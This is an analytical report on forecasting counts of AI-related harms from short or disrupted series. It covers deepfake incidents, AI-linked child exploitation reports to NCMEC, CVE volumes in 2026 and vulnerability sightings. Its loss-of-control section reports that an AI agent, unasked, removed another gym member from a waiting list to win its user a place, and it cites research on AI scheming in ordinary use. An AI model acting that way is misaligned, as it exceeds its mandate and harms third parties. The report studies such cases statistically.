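The bias in this series changes over time. According to Booth, Atherton attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny. Atherton's own searches also change the count, and the Kosovo search supplied eight of the 15 incidents in the wide count for May 2026. The database can also influence the coverage it depends on. Four days after Atherton wrote on its blog that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", the Guardian reported the claim as the finding of a study.

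The number of incidents also depends on who counts them. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, lists about 1,600 incidents in 365 days in its *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*. That is roughly 130 a month, about ten times the rate in Abraham and colleagues' data, although the database also includes incidents involving AI agents.

Editors and moderators estimating how many reports will arrive can reasonably start from the last-value forecast and use Prophet's forecast of 16.4 as a higher-growth scenario. Regulators can't use any of these forecasts to tell whether deepfakes are harming more people.

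## Abuse reports and loss-of-control reports

Even with 103 months of data, the three methods fitted to the deepfake series gave forecasts that differed by a factor of six. Some counts of AI misuse have only two or three usable values, too few to fit ARIMA or Prophet, so the forecaster must choose between simple rules and judgement.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation. It publishes a count of the reports involving generative AI, which it has tracked since January 2023. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, publishes a count of cases in which AI systems act against their users' intentions.

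### Abuse reports since 2023

The yearly totals come from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page and *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which gave the first total for 2025. The half-year totals come from NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025).

| Period | Reports involving generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| January to June 2024 | 6,835 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 440,419 |
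| 2025, as published in March 2026 | 1.5 million |
| 2025, as later revised | more than 400,000 |

The revised total for all of 2025 is lower than the total NCMEC had published for the first half alone, almost certainly because of reports from Amazon AI Services. The company filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports in the first 2025 total, and NCMEC found nothing in them that the police could act on. It had filed only 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Amazon therefore accounts for about three quarters of the increase from 2024 to the first 2025 total.

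Amazon's reports concerned data from the public web, not AI-generated material. The company scanned the data before training its models on it and reported whatever resembled known abuse material. Companies mark reports with a single "Generative AI" box, which Pfefferkorn criticises because it doesn't distinguish training data from model output. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports that the *New York Times* attributed to NCMEC, so at least 78% involved no AI-generated images.

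Most of Amazon's reports were also wrong. Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 reports from its training data. They confirmed 4,376, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671. NCMEC doesn't explain its revised total on its page, but the total is consistent with subtracting the retracted reports from 1.5 million, which leaves about 406,000.

Without Amazon, reports still rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to about 400,000, if all of Amazon AI Services' 2024 reports carried the AI mark, and sixfold if none did. The first published totals show a 22-fold rise.

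The revised total is also an imprecise measure of AI-generated abuse, because NCMEC could not tell what part AI played in more than 200,000 of the reports. Companies also leave a lot of AI-generated material unmarked. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them had marked just over 11,000.

### The simple rules on abuse reports

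At the end of 2024, a forecaster had two yearly totals, 4,700 and 67,000. The table shows how the forecasts for 2025 score against both versions of the outcome.

| Forecast for 2025 | Value | Error if actual is 1.5 million | Error if actual is 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 67,000 | 1,433,000 | 333,000 |
| Drift | 129,300 | 1,370,700 | 270,700 |
| Constant growth | 955,000 | 545,000 | 555,000 |

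Constant growth was the most accurate rule until Amazon's retraction made it the least accurate by absolute error. It is still the most accurate if errors are measured as ratios. Against the revised total, its forecast was too high by a factor of 2.4, while the last-value forecast was too low by a factor of 6. A planner who pays for each unneeded moderator would prefer to use absolute errors.

The forecasts for 2026 are even further apart:

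| Total used for 2025 | Last value | Drift | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 2.2 million | 26.8 million |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 3.7 million |

The largest of these forecasts, 26.8 million reports involving AI, is not credible because it exceeds the 21.3 million reports of every kind that NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts for 2025. Even when it starts from the revised total, the constant-growth forecast is nine times the last-value forecast.

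Forecasts of OpenAI's child exploitation reports can already be checked against the first half of 2026. OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to OpenAI itself. Constant growth from those two numbers forecasts 5.9 million for the first half of 2026, about 47 times the actual figure of 126,597 on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The last-value forecast was 41% too low, and the drift forecast of 149,107 was 18% too high. Halving the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, which helps on business series, would have given about 668,000, still about five times the actual figure.

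Drift's good result here is one case and could be luck. Constant growth's failure is easier to explain, because a count that starts near zero has a very large first growth factor, which mostly reflects the small starting value. OpenAI's count also includes repeat reports about the same content and follow-up reports on serious cases, so it can grow without any new users.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose own analysts look for and assess images, also recorded growth, but its count grew more slowly than NCMEC's. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 2.8 times that of 2025. The IWF's count depends on how much its analysts search, but it doesn't depend on companies, so a change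 in one company's software can't multiply it by ten.

Childlight, a research institute on child safety, calculated that these totals rose by more than 8,400% from 2023 to 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The calculation is right, though Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge. Because the rate compares just two yearly totals, it is a poor basis for forecasting later years.

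### Loss-of-control reports

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory collects cases that users describe in posts on X. In one, an AI agent removed another gym member from a class waiting list, without being asked, to get its user a place. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs argue for this kind of evidence in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

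The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, 93.67% more than in June, according to Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That puts June's count at 158. For August, the last-value forecast is 306, drift gives 454 and constant growth gives 593. These forecasts can't be scored here because July's count was the latest in the press coverage at the end of August. An August count below about 450 would be closer to the last-value forecast than to constant growth. Only the last-value forecast for July can be scored, and at 158 it was 148 too low.

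By December the choice of rule decides everything. The last-value forecast is still 306 a month, while constant growth reaches about 8,300.

June is also a doubtful baseline for a growth rate. Daily News reports a total of 1,664 incidents by August. If that total runs to the end of July, 1,200 of them came before June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) dates the start of monitoring to November, which would make the average before June 171 a month. Daily News reports that the observatory began in February, which would make it 300. June was below both averages, and July was 79% above the first and 2% above the second, so some of the near doubling was probably a return to normal.

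The count also depends on what people post. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that public posts on X give only a partial picture. Publicity about the observatory might lead to more posts.

### Why two points can't support a growth rate

With counts in the hundreds, and if the incidents were independent, chance alone would leave the true ratio of July to June between about 1.6 and 2.35, so the rise was real. But a forecast for August also depends on how much growth varies from month to month, and a single change from June to July can't show that, however large the counts are.

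With three points there are two changes, which is the minimum for estimating variation. Suppose that the changes in the logarithm of a series follow a bell curve. The 95% prediction interval for the next change is then:

average change ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past changes, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which allows for s being an estimate. The multiplier is about 2.3 with ten past changes and 12.7 with two.

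NCMEC's revised totals of 4,700, 67,000 and 400,000 give log changes of 2.66 and 1.79, with an average of 2.22 and a standard deviation of 0.62. The 95% interval for the next change runs from −7.4 to 11.8, or from about 260 reports in 2026 to 53 billion. The 80% interval, from about 360,000 to 38 million, is still too wide for planning.

Even the formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes all the changes come from the same process. Amazon's reports came from a new scanning programme, which no one could have predicted from the 2023 and 2024 totals.

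### What a forecaster can still do

A forecaster who has only a few data points can borrow information from elsewhere. The simplest way is to give a wide range on a logarithmic scale, which allows for the same factor of error in each direction. For the observatory, half to double the latest count gives a range of 153 to 612 for August. The width is a judgement based on two comparisons. FIRST's 90% interval for yearly software vulnerabilities is about that wide, even though FIRST has a far longer series, and the observatory's only published monthly change was close to a doubling. The range for a whole year should be much wider.

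Breaking the total down by reporter helps more when a few reporters dominate. Just over 300 companies submitted reports to the CyberTipline in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the total, which includes reports that have nothing to do with AI. A rough breakdown of the AI-related reports for 2026 could look like this:

| Reporter | 2025 | Range for 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
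| Amazon AI Services | 4,376 confirmed | 5,000 to 50,000 | New detection methods with fewer false positives |
| OpenAI | about 150,000, if the first half was typical | 200,000 to 350,000 | 126,597 already filed by June |
| All others | about 250,000 | 125,000 to 1 million | Half to four times the 2025 count |
| Total | about 400,000 | 330,000 to 1.4 million | Sum of the ranges |

The ranges are judgements, and NCMEC may not class every OpenAI report as AI-related. Adding up the low ends and the high ends also overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since the reporters are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. But the combined range is far narrower than the statistical interval, and it excludes the constant-growth forecast of 3.7 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the smaller reporters, so a forecaster should look for more data on them.

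The breakdown also shows which organizations to ask about changes in reporting. Amazon says that it improved its detection in 2026 and will include information that NCMEC can use, and NCMEC names Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI as companies whose reporting improved in early 2026. A model of past totals could not have included these changes. Someone at NCMEC who knew in early 2025 that Amazon was about to scan billions of items with a deliberately loose threshold could have predicted the surge in reports, though not its exact size. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had given "very little to almost no information" in its reports, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

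Changes in the law are easier to find out about. The US REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking, and reports from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. A forecaster who had read the act would have expected a large rise, although there was no sign of one in the earlier counts. Asking about such structural breaks in advance takes less work than modelling them afterwards.

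### Deloitte's fraud projection

In 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services projected that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, and gave a compound growth rate of 32% a year. The $40 billion figure is one of the most repeated numbers about AI misuse. It may also come from assuming constant growth from a short record, which at least roughly reproduces it. Four years of 32% growth would bring losses to $37.3 billion, and reaching $40 billion would take about 34% a year. In a constant-growth forecast, assumptions about how AI will affect fraud change the result only through the choice of growth rate.

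The forecast's starting point, $12.3 billion, matters more than its growth rate. It is very close to the $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime of all kinds that Americans reported to the FBI for 2023. Generative AI had been widely available for only about a year, so it can't have caused most of those losses. The $40 billion is better read as a forecast of total fraud losses, though people often quote it as a forecast of losses caused by AI.

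Extrapolating past losses, without considering generative AI, gives a similar number. Losses reported to the FBI were about $3.5 billion in 2019 and grew by roughly 37% a year up to 2023. Continuing that rate gives about $45 billion in 2027, more than Deloitte's figure. In 2024, the first year of the forecast, the FBI's total was $16.6 billion, close to the $16.2 billion on Deloitte's constant-growth path. But that total doesn't measure the share of fraud that involves AI.

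## Software vulnerability counts in 2026

Daily counts of software vulnerabilities go back to 1999, whereas forecasters of AI-related abuse reports had two or three yearly totals. Two groups publish vulnerability forecasts that outsiders can score. The count jumped in 2026, partly because people began using AI to search for flaws. The vulnerability data are therefore a good test of whether complex models avoid the failures seen on shorter series when they have a long history to learn from.

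CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software makers, security firms and GitHub, can give a newly found flaw a CVE number and publish a record of it. Gamblin, in the blog page *Good Data For Bad Golf*, counted 365 authorities that issued numbers in 2025. Each authority decides which flaws get a number. The Linux kernel team numbers fixes on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug", according to jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026). The total therefore measures what these organisations publish, which can change even if the number of flaws does not.

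The monthly counts come from *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Counts for past months barely change. In May 2026, the *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, by Jerry Gamblin, a principal engineer at Cisco, counted 20,293 CVEs for January to April. Epoch AI's December count for the same months was 20,264. A backtest on today's data is therefore much fairer here than one on the AI Incident Database, where editors keep adding old events.

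Yearly totals still differ by source. For 2025, Epoch AI reports 47,801, Gamblin 48,185 and FIRST 49,972. FIRST's total exceeds Gamblin's by 1,787, the number of rejected entries that Gamblin excluded.

### FIRST's record before 2026

*Vuln4Cast*, FIRST's public forecasting code, uses SARIMAX models, which add seasonal patterns and optional outside data to ARIMA models. FIRST offers them as a benchmark for other researchers to beat.

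FIRST's forecasts have tended to be too low. Quinn (2026), in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*, reports that FIRST underestimated the 2024 count by more than 6,000 and that the 2025 count ended near the top of its forecast range of 41,000 to 50,000. The table compares FIRST's errors with those the simple rules would have made on Epoch AI's counts, with drift and growth measured from 2020.

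| Forecast | 2024 (actual 39,718) | 2025 (actual 47,801) |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 28,312 (29% low) | 39,718 (17% low) |
| Drift | 32,987 (17% low) | 46,076 (4% low) |
| Constant growth | 35,562 (10% low) | 51,287 (7% high) |
| FIRST | more than 6,000 low | 7.48% error |

FIRST clearly beat the last-value forecast in 2025, but constant growth did equally well and drift did better. In 2024, FIRST's error was about as large as drift's. Two years of results are too few to rank these methods, but in those years the SARIMAX models had no advantage over a trend rule that takes one line of arithmetic.

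### CVEForecast and its baselines

Gamblin also runs CVEForecast, a free website that fits many models to the same data every day. SC Media's *AI tool predicts 17% increase in CVE disclosures in 2025* (2025) reports that at its launch in mid-2025, the site trained more than two dozen models and ranked them by MAE and MAPE on the latest six months of data. XGBoost, a decision-tree program like the one that won M5, came first with a MAPE of 4.80%.

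The project page, RogoLabs' *CVE Forecast*, lists over a dozen models from a later version. They include Prophet, ARIMA, decision trees, neural networks and simple baselines. The system retunes the models' settings every month. The page ranks the five most accurate models on the current year's data:

| Rank | Model | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LightGBM (decision trees) | 6.22% |
| 2 | Kalman filter | 6.26% |
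| 3 | TBATS (smoothing with seasonal patterns) | 7.21% |
| 4 | Random forest (decision trees) | 9.16% |
| 5 | AutoARIMA | 9.70% |

No baseline ranked in the top five. The page doesn't list the baselines' errors, but the difference in accuracy was probably real. In the first half of 2025, repeating the previous month's count would have given a MAPE of about 9%, nearly twice XGBoost's.

A ranking like this overstates how good the top models are, because when two dozen models are compared on six monthly counts, the best score is partly luck. The leader also changed between the two rankings, and the Kalman filter, which updates an estimated level much as exponential smoothing does, nearly tied for first.

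At its launch, CVEForecast forecast 46,886 CVEs for 2025, 2% below Epoch AI's total. Doubling the count for the first half of the year gives 47,180, which is 1% below. Both forecasts were good, but the year was already half over, and CVEForecast's two dozen models did not improve on doubling that year.

### Two forecasts for 2026

In February, FIRST published a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for 2026. The new model behind it aims to describe the range of possible outcomes as well as give an accurate point forecast. The constant-growth forecast from 2020 would have been 60,861, only 2% higher than FIRST's median.

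Gamblin's May update nevertheless gives FIRST's February forecast as 43,757, the sum of twelve monthly forecasts, from 3,338 for January to 3,876 for December. The monthly forecasts probably came from a separate model, because their sum is far from the yearly median and the update describes a February model trained on the patterns of 2024 and 2025. They implied that the total would fall by about 9% in 2026.

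The update reports 20,293 CVEs from January to April, 46.3% more than the 13,873 in the monthly forecasts. The first four months of 2025 held a third of that year's total. A third of FIRST's median forecast of 59,427 for 2026 is 19,809, so by that measure the count was only 2% higher than expected. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the 46.3% figure alongside the annual median, which makes the median look much less accurate than it was in April.

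The monthly forecasts were 32% too low, worse than simply repeating the counts from the same four months of 2025, which would have been 21% too low.

### The retrained model and the last value

Gamblin then retrained an exponential smoothing model on daily counts from January 2020 to the end of April 2026. It forecast 65,632 vulnerabilities for the year, and in June FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000.

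The last-value forecast needs no software and gives nearly the same number. April had 5,660 CVEs. Eight more months at that level would add 45,280 to the 20,293 already published, for a total of 65,573. The model's forecast, based on more than six years of daily data, differs by 59 CVEs.

The trend rules give much higher totals. The monthly count rose from 4,283 in January to 5,660 in April, an average increase of 459 a month, and continuing that rise gives 82,097 for the year. The count grew by an average of 9.7% a month, since (5,660/4,283)^(1/3) is 1.097, and continuing that growth gives about 90,650.

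All of these forecasts were too low. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 a day later. Epoch AI counted 109,348 up to 5 December. If the rest of December matches November's daily rate, the 2026 total will be about 124,000.

| Forecast for 2026 | Total | Shortfall against 124,000 |
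|---|---|---|
| FIRST's monthly forecasts, February | 43,757 | 65% |
| FIRST's median, February | 59,427 | 52% |
| Last value, from April | 65,573 | 47% |
| Retrained exponential smoothing | 65,632 | 47% |
| Drift, from January to April | 82,097 | 34% |
| Constant growth, from January to April | 90,650 | 27% |

### The same rules in earlier springs

The table seems to favour constant growth, but nobody knew in April that growth would speed up. A fairer question is which rule a forecaster would have had reason to trust at that point. Applying both rules at the end of April in each earlier year, again on Epoch AI's counts, gives these errors for the yearly total:

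| Year | Last value | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7% high | 28.5% high |
| 2022 | 1.6% low | 0.8% high |
| 2023 | 4.6% low | 5.1% high |
| 2024 | 3.2% high | 53.5% high |
| 2025 | 0.8% high | 4.4% low |
| Average size of error | 2.6% | 18.5% |

In spring 2025 the count had fallen slightly since January, so the constant-growth forecast was a further fall, to 45,710. The last-value forecast was 48,165, within 400 of the outcome. Spring 2024 is the most useful comparison because monthly growth was 11.7%, faster than in spring 2026. The constant-growth forecast for 2024 was about 61,000 CVEs, but fewer than 40,000 appeared. The Linux kernel team had started issuing CVE numbers that February, which raised the count but did not keep it growing at that rate.

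A careful forecaster at the end of April 2026 would therefore have chosen the last-value forecast and missed by almost half. That forecast had a good record because the count had stayed fairly level after April in earlier years.

The constant-growth forecast also depends heavily on the starting month. Measuring growth from February instead of January gives about 102,500 for 2026. Measuring it from March gives about 57,200, because April's count was lower than March's.

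jericho.blog gives an older example of growth that stopped. Its total rose by more than 6,000 in 2021, which caused similar alarm, and then fell by 591 in 2022. Epoch AI's count rose by nearly 4,800 in 2022, so the two sources probably assign CVEs to years differently. A forecaster's view of whether that jump continued depends on which of them they consulted.

### Why fitted models keep missing after a break

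A method with random errors should be too high about as often as it is too low, but after a structural break the errors are all in the same direction. The retrained model's forecasts were too low by 1,498 in May, 3,995 in July, 9,186 in September and 11,630 in November. It forecast between 5,300 and 6,200 vulnerabilities a month for the rest of the year because its data contained no evidence for a different range.

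A refitted model adapts only slowly to a new growth rate if it gives old data much weight. Suppose a model estimates average monthly growth using the 76 months from January 2020 through April 2026. If the growth rate then changes, the first month at the new rate makes up about 1/77 of the estimate. After six months, the new rate has a weight of only 7%.

Exponential smoothing forgets faster, but it lags too. If a series starts to rise by d each month, the errors of smoothing without a trend follow this rule:

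next error = d + (1 − α) × current error

The error grows until it settles at d/α, where d is the average monthly rise in the count. From April to October 2026, d was 1,892. The error of the last-value forecast (α = 1) would therefore settle at 1,892, and with α = 0.5 the error would approach 3,784.

Differencing quickly removes a break from the data, so the last-value forecast misses a jump to a new level only once. Differencing twice does the same for a break in growth, by assuming that the next change will equal the latest one. This is the drift forecast with only one past change in the average. If a count begins to rise by 2,000 a month, this forecast misses the first rise but predicts the second.

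The latest-change forecast is, however, more sensitive to chance than the last-value forecast. Suppose a count has no trend and varies randomly around a fixed level with variance σ². The last-value forecast has an error variance of 2σ², since both the latest count and the next one contain noise. The latest-change forecast is twice the latest count minus the one before, so its error variance is σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ². Its typical error is therefore √3, or about 1.73, times that of the last-value forecast.

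The table compares the two rules' MAE, in CVEs, on real data, forecasting one month ahead and updating every month.

| Rule | 2025 | May to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 581 | 1,653 |
| Drift, latest change only | 979 | 823 |
| Constant growth, latest factor only | 970 | 933 |
| Average of last value and drift | 777 | 1,096 |

In 2025, the drift forecast's error was 1.69 times that of the last-value forecast, close to the theoretical 1.73 for a series without a trend. During the 2026 surge, drift's error was half that of the last-value forecast. The average of the two forecasts was never the least accurate of the three, which is the usual benefit of combining forecasts.

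The faster rules have their own weakness when a surge slows. The count rose by more than 2,000 in October but by only 222 in November. Drift forecast another rise of more than 2,000 and was 1,857 too high, while the last-value forecast was only 222 too low. A stop in growth is also a break, and even a rule that adapts in one month misses the month when the break happens.

No method based on past counts could have predicted when the 2026 surge would start. In April, the latest-change rule forecast a slight fall for May, but the count rose by 1,175. The useful information was in the plans of the organisations that issue CVE numbers and in the abilities of newly released AI models.

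### Cataloguing first, then AI

The surge seems to have had two successive causes, the first of which was increased cataloguing. From January to April 2026, GitHub issued 4,313 CVE numbers, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, and VulnCheck issued 837, up from 26. GitHub had expanded its team and was giving numbers to older flaws that it had previously listed only in its own database. VulnCheck assigns numbers to flaws that no other authority has claimed.

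Their combined increase of 4,339 is only about two thirds of the 6,420 by which the count exceeded the monthly forecasts, so other causes were already contributing. According to the update, GitHub's growth would probably level off once it had worked through its old entries.

The second cause was AI-assisted discovery. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws autonomously, and Epoch AI notes a large jump in new records at the same time. Monthly counts tripled between April and October. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen.

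There is less direct evidence for that share. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identifies only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of Epoch AI's count for the first half of the year. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic, or about 0.5% of the year's total. Researchers don't have to say which tools they used, so these figures are a minimum. But the case that AI caused most of the surge depends mainly on its timing and on the judgement of people who process the records.

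There were some signs of further growth. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, and VulnCheck found that only 126 of them had become published CVEs by mid-year. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* explains that cataloguing is a human process, and that only 24 of the 100 largest numbering authorities had sped up over the previous 18 months. Such a backlog can add to the count for months. Many findings may never receive a CVE number, so the backlog is a poor basis for an exact forecast, but it was a reason to consider totals well above 66,000.

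In the update, Gamblin predicted that AI-assisted auditing would become important in the second half of 2026 and warned that the model assumed current publication patterns would persist. This prediction was right, but the model had no way to include it.

Growth rates also differ between counts. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, a little more than double. Epoch AI's count nearly tripled over the same months. A constant-growth forecast fitted to one series therefore can't be applied to the other.

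### The value of the wide interval

FIRST's median forecast was too low by half, but its 90% interval nearly contained the outcome. The count needs 8,325 more CVEs after 5 December to pass the interval's upper limit of 117,673. At November's rate, it will pass that limit around 20 December and finish the year about 5% above it. A security team that had prepared only for the median would have run out of capacity in September. A team that had also planned for the 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs that FIRST called "entirely possible" would have come much closer to having enough.

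The interval is wide because FIRST deliberately changed its method. The upper end of the 2025 forecast had been 50,000, and the count finished 28 short of it. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, told Computer Weekly that the new method allows asymmetric intervals because the count is more likely to rise than to fall (*CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). According to FIRST, the model also accounts for a structural change in publication patterns in 2017 and 2018. It can't predict when another such change will happen, but its intervals can allow for one.

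The interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as both limits are a factor of 1.98 from the median. If FIRST's forecast follows a bell curve on that scale, it implies about a 10% chance of a total above 100,000 and about a 4% chance of one above 124,000, so the result was surprising but not extremely so.

The same calculation gives about a 30% chance that 2026 would have fewer CVEs than 2025, although the count had risen every year since 2017. The lower limit of 30,012 would have required a fall of 37%. An interval of the same width on a logarithmic scale, moved upwards, would have contained the likely outcome and given less of its range to steep falls. Quinn similarly noted in February that a repeat of FIRST's earlier underestimate would push the count towards the high end.

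FIRST's longer-range forecasts needed the same correction. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives medians of 51,018 vulnerabilities for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, both below the median for 2026. The count for September to November 2026 alone was 49,146.

### Flaws that attackers use

Attackers use only a small fraction of CVEs, so a rise in the total creates less urgent work than it might appear to. VulnCheck found that the number of CVEs rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose 10%. Exploited flaws were equivalent to 2.7% of new CVEs in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

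The gap may have narrowed since. VulnCheck still put the share of flaws exploited near 1.4% in November, after monthly counts had more than doubled from their June level, so the number of exploited flaws is growing too. On Google's narrower measure, 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That monthly rate is 67% higher, close to the 79% rise in the rate of new CVEs.

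Gamblin's update forecast urgent flaws separately. It counted a CVE as urgent if the US cybersecurity agency lists it as exploited or if a FIRST scoring model gives it more than a 10% chance of exploitation. It forecast 7,773 CVEs for GitHub between May and December, of which only 47 were urgent. A team that uses this standard to decide what to patch needs a forecast of urgent CVEs, and an error of tens of thousands in the total may hardly affect its workload. The same error would change the workload of a team that reads every new record, as NIST's analysts did until April.

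## Sightings of individual vulnerabilities

A security team that can't act on every newly published vulnerability wants to know which ones attackers will use next week. That requires a separate forecast for each vulnerability, often from only a few days of history. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) collects data for this purpose. It records sightings, which are dated observations that someone has discussed a vulnerability, published code that exploits it or used it in an attack. Many are recorded automatically. For example, CIRCL's *Sightings* page lists attacks that Shadowserver's decoy computers detected on 8 October 2026.

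Daily counts of sightings are mostly zeros, with short bursts. Counts of rare AI incidents, such as the self-driving series, can look similar. On the sightings data, a more complex model clearly beat the simple rules, but only after it could learn from many other vulnerabilities.

### Seasonal models, Poisson regression and decay curves

In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) began with SARIMAX, the type of model that FIRST uses for total CVE counts. A seasonal version sometimes predicted negative counts. They then removed the seasonal terms, took the logarithm of each count plus one, and added a severity score that a language model computes from the vulnerability's description. This captured the peaks slightly better, but the intervals often still spanned many orders of magnitude.

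One reason is that a vulnerability's severity score barely changes after publication, so the model can't learn much from it. ARIMA-type models also need roughly 50 to 100 observations for reliable estimates, while most of these vulnerabilities had 10 to 30 days of data. After a sudden spike, the model tended to forecast that sightings would fall below zero.

Poisson regression can't forecast negative counts, and its forecasts were steadier, particularly on weekly totals. For vulnerabilities past their peak, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also fitted a decay curve:

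sightings on day t = a × e^(−b × t) + c

With a = 20, b = 0.5 and c = 1, for example, the decay curve a·e^(−bt) + c falls from 21 sightings on day 0 to 8.4 on day 2 and 1.6 on day 7. The curve doesn't work while sightings are still rising. Poisson regression can forecast too many sightings by continuing earlier growth, as it did when one vulnerability's sightings after 1 November 2025 were left out of its data.

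They judged these methods by looking at charts. That was enough to reject SARIMAX but not to rank the other methods.

### Scoring a range of possible outcomes

In their follow-up, *Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) ran a rolling backtest in which each model forecast the next seven daily sighting counts. Each forecast consisted of at least 1,000 simulated futures. A single number would be of little use to defenders, because the most likely count is often zero even when a burst is possible.

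They scored the simulations with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance between simulated values and the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of simulated values

ECMWF's *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* explains that the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error. The second term of the CRPS gives credit for spread, so a forecaster gains nothing by hiding real uncertainty.

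Suppose, for example, that a count is 0 on three days out of four and 4 on the remaining day.

| Forecast | CRPS if the count is 0 | CRPS if the count is 4 | Average over four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Always 1, the mean | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 75% chance of 0, 25% chance of 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

When counts are sparse, zero has the lowest average error of any single-number forecast, which is why always forecasting zero did so well in the test of TimesFM-3. The CRPS instead gives the best average score to the forecast with the correct probabilities.

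Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also measured calibration, or whether events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. They recorded where each outcome fell among the simulated values. If the probabilities are right, these positions are spread evenly, and the calibration error measures how uneven they are. They used this method instead of interval coverage, which is misleading here because an interval that contains only zero covers most days.

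### The hurdle negative-binomial model

A hurdle model separates whether anything happens on a day from how much happens. It simulates a day as follows:

1. It draws at random whether the day is active, with probability p.
2. If the day is inactive, the count is 0.
3. If the day is active, it draws a burst size of at least 1 from a distribution with mean λ.

The model estimates p from the share of past days with sightings and λ from the average count on those days. A single distribution would have to fit the many zeros and the large bursts with the same parameters.

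The burst sizes come from a negative binomial distribution, which the hackathon team also used for incident totals. A larger value of its parameter α, which equals 1/k in that team's version, means more variation. Across 24 well-known vulnerabilities, about 21% of days were active, the average burst had 2.14 sightings and α was 4.52. With these values, about 2.8% of bursts have ten or more sightings. If the number of sightings after the first in each burst followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, only about three in a million bursts would be that large.

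### Forecasts from one vulnerability's own history

The first comparison used five vulnerabilities with enough history and 2,296 forecasts per model. The table shows eight of the nine models.

| Model | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last seven days | 0.274 | 0.146 |
| Hurdle, negative binomial | 0.308 | 0.071 |
| Hurdle, Poisson | 0.321 | 0.105 |
| Last value | 0.321 | 0.172 |
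| Negative binomial, constant rate | 0.377 | 0.230 |
| Poisson, time trend | 0.426 | 0.180 |
| Poisson, constant rate | 0.579 | 0.282 |
| Negative binomial, time trend | 4.532 | 0.286 |

The seven-day rolling mean was the most accurate method. The negative-binomial hurdle model had half the rolling mean's calibration error, so it would be better for anyone who needs reliable probabilities. The last-value forecast was as accurate as the Poisson hurdle model.

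Adding a time trend made the error of the negative binomial model 12 times larger. The model fits a growth rate and extends it exponentially, so a burst near the end of a short history can produce an enormous forecast. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that time trends are harmful on such series. The evidence is slightly weaker than their conclusion, because the Poisson model did better with a trend than without one. But even occasional errors of this size would be unacceptable in a system that automatically forecasts thousands of vulnerabilities.

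### Shrinking estimates towards past series

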